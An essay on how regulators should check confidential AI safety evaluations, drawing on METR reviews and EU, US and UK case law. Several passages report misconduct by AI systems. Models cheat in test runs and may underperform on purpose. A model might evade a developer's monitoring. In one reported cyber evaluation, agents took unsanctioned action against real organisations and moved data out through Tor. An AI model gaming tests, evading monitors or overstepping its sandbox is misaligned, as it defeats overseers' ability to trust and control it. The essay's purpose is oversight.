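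METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 1% chance and someone who thought there was a 45% chance would give the same answer. Five employees first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. The accurate summary was that fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and that one did not answer the question.

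METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding before a model's release would not have that record of use.

The review took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. METR rated each of Anthropic's main claims separately for the clarity of its evidence, the strength of its reasoning and whether METR agreed with it. Regulators could copy this method, because a reviewer who asks only whether a conclusion is true can easily miss that it is poorly supported. But a regulator would still be reading documents that the developer chose to supply, and METR received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

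### Sampling transcripts

A transcript records everything a model did during a test, including the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote down. Transcripts show whether a success was genuine and whether a failure was the model's fault. The regulator, not the developer, should choose at random which ones to read.

A regulator who reads only a few transcripts can easily miss cheating. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, the five random samples that the European code of practice guarantees would contain no cheating about 77% of the time. The regulator would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. An official who finds no cheating in five transcripts can therefore conclude that it is probably not rampant, which is useful, but little more.

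Reading 59 transcripts of agents that worked for hours is slow, but AI tools can do the first sorting. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. AISI has released an open-source tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

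Even a complete set of transcripts covers only the tests that were run, so it cannot show that the testers gave up too early or that a better prompt would have produced a dangerous result. A model's written reasoning may also leave out the real reason for the model's actions.

### Running some of the tests again

The regulator can repeat a sample of the tasks if it can compel access to the model or the developer agrees. This catches invented or mistaken results. It also shows whether the evaluated model is the one the developer intends to sell. Huawei's testing centre faced the same problem with source code, and could not fully confirm that the code it examined matched the code in the products.

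Because models do not give the same answer every time, a different result does not prove that the original was wrong. A model that solves a task half the time will succeed three or fewer times in about one of every six sets of ten attempts. The regulator therefore needs more repetitions where the outcome is more uncertain. AISI has published software, optstop, that automatically repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

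Dangerous tests need secure facilities as well as computing power, and AISI needed outside specialists to build its hardened test network. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A telecoms or financial regulator with less experience than AISI should probably not run such tests itself.

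A regulator that repeats a test also repeats its faults. If it reran METR's tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol and marked cheating as failure, it would probably get close to METR's figure of 11.3 hours, and the agreement would make that figure look more certain than it is.

### Commissioning a second evaluator

A second evaluator can use different tasks, instructions and scoring rules, so it can expose faults that rerunning the original evaluation would repeat. But the regulator pays for weeks of specialist work, and another organisation holds the developer's secrets. Few organisations can do the work, and they tend to depend on developers for access.

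METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but that companies give it access to models and computing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

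A regulator can remove much of its dependence on the developer by hiring the evaluator directly, under a contract that requires a full report to the regulator even if the developer objects. The developer could still ask for redactions in any public version.

Two evaluators can be wrong in the same way. If both use SWE-bench Pro, they share its broken tasks, and a model that recognises one test environment may recognise the other. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the second evaluator used private tasks that the developer had never seen. If they disagree, the regulator has to find out why before choosing a number, and should not average the results. METR's figures of 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, for example, have no meaningful average because they measure different things about the same runs.

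### Placing evaluators inside the developer

Testing a finished model cannot answer every question. METR noted that nobody can check from the outside whether training has merely taught a model to evade the developer's monitoring, because checking this requires deep access to internal systems. The most thorough check is therefore to put evaluators inside the company.

METR tried this at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Its team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, data on model training and interviews with staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds its own successors). METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the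 speed-up.

The access affected METR's view of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models had not yet reached its threshold for accelerating research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

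Evidence can be hard to interpret even with inside access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain about it. Some of the evidence was also self-reported: users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, in informal polls and interviews described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR had doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, so this figure deserves less weight than the test scores.

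The method is expensive, and many decisions cannot wait 11 weeks. The developer still decides what evaluators see unless the law gives them a right of access, and METR's access at Anthropic had some limits. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating the evaluators and having someone outside the company review their conclusions would help.

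### Telling the public how deep the check went

A regulator that cannot publish an evaluation can still tell the public how it checked the evaluation and whether the conclusions depended on the secret part. METR has developed a practice for this in its agreements with developers. It states at the top of its recent reports whether the company removed anything and, if so, whether the conclusions depended on what was removed.

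METR's statements about redactions are informative because they differ. For a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In November, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers advance faster. Readers of the November report therefore know that they have to trust METR's judgment much more.

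A reviewer that has seen the unredacted text can also assess the redactions. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) looked at the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, how material they were, and whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's. A regulator could publish its findings on the same four points without revealing the redacted text. Whether the balance is fair is a legal judgment that a regulator is better placed to make than a nonprofit that needs the company's cooperation.

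METR has also moved towards terms that give the developer less control. In the spring and in October, Anthropic could veto the publication of a review, though it did not. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions. The November agreement gave METR an explicit right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered.

METR's recommendations for assessing the loss of control over AI cover what reports should contain. They set out how to analyse a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing, and how much AI is accelerating its research. A fixed list of questions like this would let a regulator compare two developers and notice when one leaves a question unanswered.

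A regulator should also state how thorough its check was. METR grades the faults it finds as minor, significant or critical, and states what access its reviewers had, so a reader can see that the October review used only Anthropic's report and the November ones drew on extensive internal data. "We reviewed the evaluation" could describe either kind of review. A regulator can state what kind of material its staff used, and how many transcripts they read, without disclosing anything about the model.

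## Applying these duties to decisions based on confidential AI evaluations

No court appears to have ruled on whether a regulator may rely on a confidential AI safety evaluation. The Anthropic rulings come closest, but the judges were reviewing an official's argument about a supplier, and the government had put the record on a public docket.

In another American lawsuit, filed on 1 September 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sought records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models, according to Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government soon released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", wrote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing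 Framework* reports that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit. Those documents might show how officials test models, but they would not settle how much a regulator must know before it acts on the results.

For now, the argument for applying the existing duties to AI evaluations relies on analogies with cases about refugees, sanctions, telecoms, fuel and pesticides. A court could reject any of these analogies.

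### A two-page opinion about a dangerous model

Suppose a company plans to release a new AI model in three weeks. A government institute has tested the model and sends the regulator a confidential two-page opinion. The institute writes that the model, with its safeguards removed, broke into 14 of 20 simulated company networks. It adds that the model gives attackers materially more help than they could get elsewhere, and that releasing it would pose a serious risk. It attaches no transcripts. The regulator limits access to the model to 50 approved organisations.

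The opinion contains one fact, the 14 break-ins, so the regulator knows more than Hungary's asylum office did in *GM*. But the institute reported only what happened with the model's safeguards off, and the public would get the model with them on. An official without technical training could notice this gap and question the institute about it.

| What the institute wrote | What the regulator should ask |
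|---|---|
| The model broke into 14 of 20 simulated networks | Was anyone defending the networks, and did the model start with a password or another advantage? |
| It gives attackers materially more help than they could get elsewhere | Which other models did the institute test under the same conditions? |
| Releasing it would pose a serious risk | How many networks did it break into with its safeguards on? |

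The answer to the last question could change the decision. If the model broke into one network with its safeguards on, the main danger is that someone will steal it or get around the safeguards, and better security might be enough. If it broke into 12 networks, a restriction is much easier to justify.

In the EU, the regulator would be the European Commission, using its power under Article 93 of the AI Act to request measures from a developer. *GM* interpreted asylum directives, so it would apply only by analogy. The developer has a more direct argument under the Charter, which binds the Commission itself. In *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice also required the Commission to examine objections carefully and to consider asking for the evidence behind another body's summary. If the developer disputes the 14 break-ins, a two-page summary is unlikely to be a sufficiently solid factual basis.

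If the institute refuses to send its transcripts, perhaps because it wants to use the same tests on other models, the Commission can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out how. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can order the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. With these powers, the Commission could not easily argue that it had to take the institute's word.

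Federal testing of AI models in the United States is voluntary, so this example assumes that Congress has given an agency the power to restrict them. A court would ask whether the agency's reliance on the institute was arbitrary. Under *Ergon*, a court may reject an agency's decision if a careful reader could see the flaw in the advice it adopted, and the missing result with safeguards on is such a flaw. The agency would also have to explain how much weight it gave the opinion. But the D.C. Circuit was much more lenient when it upheld the designation of Anthropic, accepting a reasonable worry that Claude might fail as enough. The invented case is probably closer to *Ergon* because it involves a commercial release in peacetime, not the military's own purchases.

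British regulators have no AI-specific power to restrict a release either, so this example assumes that Parliament has created one. Reading the two pages and getting answers to the three questions would probably satisfy the lenient English duty of inquiry. If the regulator did not ask those questions, the developer's best argument would come from *Tameside*, which requires a decision-maker to ask the right question. If the statutory test is whether a public release would be dangerous, the institute answered a different question, because it tested a version the public will not get.

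### What the regulator should write down

An American court reviews the documents the agency had when it decided. Judge David Tatel explained in a concurring opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008) that if the court sees less than the agency saw, a party can hold back evidence that hurts its case. Under this rule, a regulator that read only the two pages could not defend its decision with 300 pages of transcripts that the institute handed over after the developer sued. If the regulator did read the transcripts, all of them belong in the administrative record, including those from the six networks the model failed to break into.

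English courts do not limit themselves to a fixed record in the same way, but a note written on the day of the decision is more convincing than an explanation written after the developer has sued. In the EU, the authority has to show that its reasons are well founded, so it also needs to keep the evidence behind them.

In all three systems, the file should record which version of the model the institute tested, the regulator's questions and the institute's answers. It should also explain how much weight the regulator gave the opinion and why a milder measure would not have been enough. For example, the regulator might write that it relied on the result of testing the model without safeguards because thieves had copied an earlier model from the same developer. A judge can check whether that theft happened and whether it supports the restriction, but has nothing similar to check if the regulator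 writes only that it "took the institute's advice into account".

### What the developer learns

A useful gist of the institute's opinion might state that the institute tested version 2.1 of the model in May with the safeguards off, and that the model usually got into networks by exploiting a flaw in login servers. The developer could then rerun similar attacks, look for a mistake in the institute's set-up or train the model to refuse such requests, without seeing the institute's prompts or its list of target networks.

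In the EU, the developer must learn at least the essence of the grounds for a decision. Article 94 of the AI Act adds procedural rights by applying Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on checking products for sale, to developers of general-purpose models, "without prejudice to more specific procedural rights" in the Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. RGPD's *Article 94*, a brief online guide, summarises these rights as being informed about procedures, presenting views and challenging decisions.

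The European Commission's 2026 regulation has much more detailed safeguards, but they cover only proceedings that may end in a fine. In those proceedings, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer receives every document that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted documents if they agree not to pass the contents on. In exceptional cases, the Commission may refuse this access if the likely harm to whoever supplied a document outweighs the document's importance for the developer's reply.

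This arrangement would suit the institute's opinion, because an outside expert could test the 14 break-ins without the developer learning the tasks. But the access does not cover national authorities' confidential information and internal documents, which could exclude much of what a government institute writes. These rules also do not apply when the Commission restricts a model without considering a fine, although the restriction could cost the developer far more than a fine would. The regulation does not appear to prevent the Commission from following the same steps voluntarily, and doing so would make its decision easier to defend.

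In the United States, a developer with a protected interest at stake could count on seeing only the unclassified material before the restriction. It would have a strong claim to see the institute's opinion if that opinion was confidential but unclassified, but if the institute classified all of it, the developer could be left as uninformed as the Saudi pilots were.

The English duty of fairness would very often require a regulator to give an AI developer a gist of a confidential evaluation, though a company has a weaker claim to one than a terrorism suspect under curfew. In *LetterOne*, a gist and three rounds of written representations were enough. One round of representations on a two-page gist would probably be fair if the restriction were temporary, but a permanent restriction would call for more.

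### When the regulator cannot wait

An emergency mostly changes the order of these steps. If the opinion arrives the evening before the release, the regulator can read the two pages in ten minutes and telephone the institute that night to ask about the safeguards. It can hear the developer the following week.

The European Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, including a ban on putting a model on the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and evidence that, at first sight, the developer has infringed the Act. Even if the risk is serious, the Commission would therefore have to identify a duty that the developer seems to have neglected, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks. The regulation sets no maximum duration for these measures, so the Commission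 should set an end date.

American officials may act before a hearing if they show a specific need, and *Hesai* requires them to support it with facts about the particular company. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's case was urgent partly because of the war with Iran. A planned model release is a weaker reason to act before a hearing, since the regulator could ask the developer to postpone the release while the developer replies. It becomes a strong reason if the developer refuses or intends to publish the weights, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

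The UK Supreme Court quashed the Treasury's order against Bank Mellat partly because the Treasury had not let the bank respond first. A regulator that cannot wait for a response should therefore issue a temporary order, hear the developer within days and then make a new decision. The Commerce Department could have done this with Claude Fable 5, since the model was offline for 18 days, which was enough time to give Anthropic a summary of the evidence and consider a reply.

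### Clearing a model on the developer's own tests

In the reverse case, the developer sends the regulator its own confidential evaluation, which reports that the model broke into only one of 20 simulated networks. The regulator accepts the result and lets the model go on sale.

Most of the protections for affected parties, such as the gist, the hearing and the special advocate, do not help here, because the only party before the regulator is happy with the decision. If the evaluation is wrong, those harmed could include patients of a hospital that criminals attack a year later with the model's help. These patients do not know about the decision, cannot see the tests, and would struggle to persuade a court before the attack that the clearance had harmed them in particular.

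This imbalance can also mislead a regulator about its own errors. Suppose it judges 100 models, of which ten are dangerous. It wrongly restricts five safe models and clears three dangerous ones. The five developers complain, and some of them sue, but no one complains about the three dangerous models until something goes wrong. A regulator that judged itself by the complaints it received would conclude that it was too strict.

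The best legal guide to this situation is *Blaise* (Case C-616/17), a 2019 pesticide judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In September 2016, Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller in shops in south-west France. At their trial they argued that they had acted to protect public health. The criminal court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide law was valid, partly because manufacturers carry out the safety tests themselves and nobody has to repeat them independently.

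The Court upheld the law. Because a manufacturer has to prove that its product is safe, it makes sense for the manufacturer to supply the tests. But the authorities must assess the application independently. They may not rely on a study unless the manufacturer has shown that a reliable institution carried it out by accepted scientific methods. If that evidence is insufficient, they must ask for more. They must also consider evidence that contradicts the manufacturer's studies, and they may not give those studies the greatest weight in every case. If the manufacturer has not proved that the product is safe, they must refuse approval and need not carry out a second assessment of their own. The Court added that "cursory tests" could not exclude long-term toxicity.

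Under the judgment, the regulator could rely on the developer's tests of the AI model without commissioning new ones. It would first have to establish who ran the tests and how, including how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. It would also have to look for conflicting evidence. If an independent group had published an experiment in which the same model broke into nine similar networks, the regulator could not clear the model without explaining why the results differed.

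The analogy has two weaknesses. First, EU law sets detailed data requirements for pesticides, whereas testers of AI models still disagree about basic matters such as how to score cheating. A regulator that asks for "accepted scientific methods" may find that experts accept several, with very different results. Second, pesticides need approval before sale, so a product stays off the market while the authorities are in doubt. The AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to obtain approval. The closest equivalent to clearance is the Commission's decision to do nothing after reading a developer's report, so a model goes on sale even if the Commission remains in doubt. *Blaise* would fit much better if a legislature required approval for the most capable models.

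### Letting outsiders see the tests

Independent scientists could make up for the missing objector if they could read the studies. Four Members of the European Parliament sought such access in the General Court in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found it unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The two agencies disagreed partly because EFSA had used unpublished studies that the cancer agency had not assessed.

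EFSA gave the four politicians the raw data and findings of 75 unpublished studies. It withheld the descriptions of methods and the discussions of results to protect the companies' commercial interests, and argued that outsiders could check its conclusion without them. The politicians sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, and the General Court annulled EFSA's refusal.

An AI researcher would need the same parts of an evaluation that EFSA held back. A result such as "one of 20 networks" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the model had to try or what tools it had. But the politicians won under a special rule that probably would not help the researcher. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about "emissions into the environment", so companies cannot block disclosure by citing their commercial interests. Glyphosate qualifies because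 farmers spray it on fields, but releasing an AI model is not literally an emission. Under the ordinary rule, an EU institution must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. The researcher would therefore have to prove that public interest, which the law presumed for the politicians.

One part of the General Court's reasoning does apply to AI evaluations. EFSA objected that the studies exposed rats and mice to doses far above anything people normally encounter. The court replied that what mattered was the studies' purpose, which was to find out whether glyphosate causes cancer in humans. A developer might similarly argue that tests run without safeguards provide no information about the product it sells. A regulator could answer that the tests are meant to show what the model could do if someone got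 past the safeguards.

*American Radio Relay League* concerned secrecy in rulemaking. The FCC had allowed companies to provide internet access over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It relied partly on five studies by its own engineers, but published them only after it had adopted the rule, with some passages removed. A heading on one redacted page, "New Information Arguing for Caution", was still visible. The D.C. Circuit read the unredacted pages and sent the rule back to the agency so that the public could comment on the complete studies. It held that the FCC could not rely on a study while hiding parts that might contain "contrary evidence, inconvenient qualifications, or relevant explanations of the methodology employed".

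The court called its holding narrow. It applies when an agency makes a general rule after inviting public comment, so it would not directly cover a decision to clear one model. It could matter if an agency relied on confidential evaluations to adopt a rule exempting all models that score below a certain level. Even then, the agency could argue that a developer's evaluation may contain trade secrets. The FCC did not have that argument because its own staff had written the studies and no company's secrets were at stake.

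The ruling's legal basis is also open to challenge. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented in part, citing a 1978 decision that limits judges' power to order agencies to follow extra procedures. The majority replied that the statute already gave the public a right to comment, and that this right means little if the agency withholds the studies it relies on.

Since neither case would reliably open an AI evaluation to outsiders, a regulator that wants criticism has to arrange it. It could publish a developer's claim that a named model cannot break into a defended company network, describe the kind of tests behind the claim, and invite evidence for three weeks. In *Blaise*, the Court accepted that more transparency might improve risk assessment because the public could argue against approval. The regulator could also appoint an expert to read the confidential evaluation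 and argue against clearance. The expert would resemble a special advocate but would not face a special advocate's main difficulty, which is needing instructions from an excluded client.

### How far the analogies hold

A company that cannot sell a model is much less desperate than the refugee in *GM* or the families in *NW and PQ*, and a large developer can hire lawyers and rerun the institute's tests within days. This is a reason to give companies shorter deadlines, and outside EU law it may justify telling them less. It is a poor reason to let the regulator read less, because the duty of inquiry also protects everyone who depends on a correct decision. A careless decision can deprive hospitals of a useful tool or, if it clears an unsafe model, expose them to attack.

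A more serious problem for the comparison is how quickly AI models and their risks change. In 2017, the European Commission renewed its approval of glyphosate for only five years because new information about the chemical was appearing unusually fast. For an AI model, even one year may be too long. A developer can release a new version every few months, and an old version may become more dangerous when users find better instructions or connect it to new tools. By the time a court rules on a restriction, the developer may have withdrawn the model.

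Regulators can deal with some of this in the decision itself. An opinion on one version of a model should not decide what happens to a later version, so the decision can name the exact version, set a date for new tests, and list changes that would reopen the question, such as a large increase in the computing power that users can apply to a task. Similarly, the European Commission's 2026 regulation lets the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a model's systemic risks change significantly or if the developer supplied misleading information.

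Trade secrets are easier to handle than intelligence sources, and the developer's own secrets are no obstacle to informing the developer. Disclosing the institute's secrets, such as its unpublished tests, might spoil them because the developer could train its next model on them. Replacing the tests would be expensive, but disclosing them would not endanger lives, as exposing an informant could. The institute could show the developer five of its 20 networks and keep the rest for later. But if the restriction rests on espionage, such as a report that a foreign army plans to use the model, the regulator would face the same difficulty as in a passport or telecoms case.

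Regulators should also make companies justify their claims of secrecy. In March 2026 a California federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend a state law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's argument "generalized", because the company had not shown how its data differed from its competitors'. The ruling was only preliminary, and the law requires much less disclosure than publishing a safety test would. In fine proceedings, the European Commission may likewise require a company to justify each confidentiality claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so.

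### Objections to a duty to examine

Wider access to evaluations could leak dangerous detail, since a full report on how a model took over a network may show readers how to do the same. However, most of the duty concerns the regulator's own staff, who can read the report in a secure room, and the European rules let the Commission confine some file access to its premises. Publication is more dangerous, because criminals can learn which model to steal even from a cautious announcement that a particular model can break into hospital networks. The regulator may therefore have to delay naming the model until the developer has improved its security.

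When a regulator is considering whether to clear an unreleased model, delay harms the developer, who can reduce that harm by submitting complete evidence early. If a dangerous model is already on sale, delay harms the public, so a short interim order is the right response. A careful check need not take long if the regulator reads the full evaluation without running new tests. The objection about delay is strongest if every small update triggers a complete review, so regulators should save the full procedure for changes that could plausibly alter the result.

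Developers might also stop cooperating, which is a serious worry in Britain and the United States, where testing before release is voluntary. If every result could lead to a restriction or a public dispute, a company's lawyers might advise it to stop sharing models. The European Commission's rules for fine proceedings might also discourage outside researchers who depend on the accused developer for access, because anyone who volunteers a document accepts that the developer's representatives may see it.

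In the restriction case, though, the duty works in the developer's favour. A company has more reason to cooperate with a regulator that will question the institute, send a gist and consider a reply than with one that may act overnight on a two-page document it has not examined. A developer's threat to withdraw is more credible when outsiders demand to see its own tests. Regulators can partly address this threat by keeping prompts and source code confidential and publishing only an account of their own checks. They also have leverage if the developer needs clearance, because they can refuse it when the evidence is inadequate. A regulator without that power depends on the developer's goodwill and may have to accept too little access to justify a public assurance that the model is safe.
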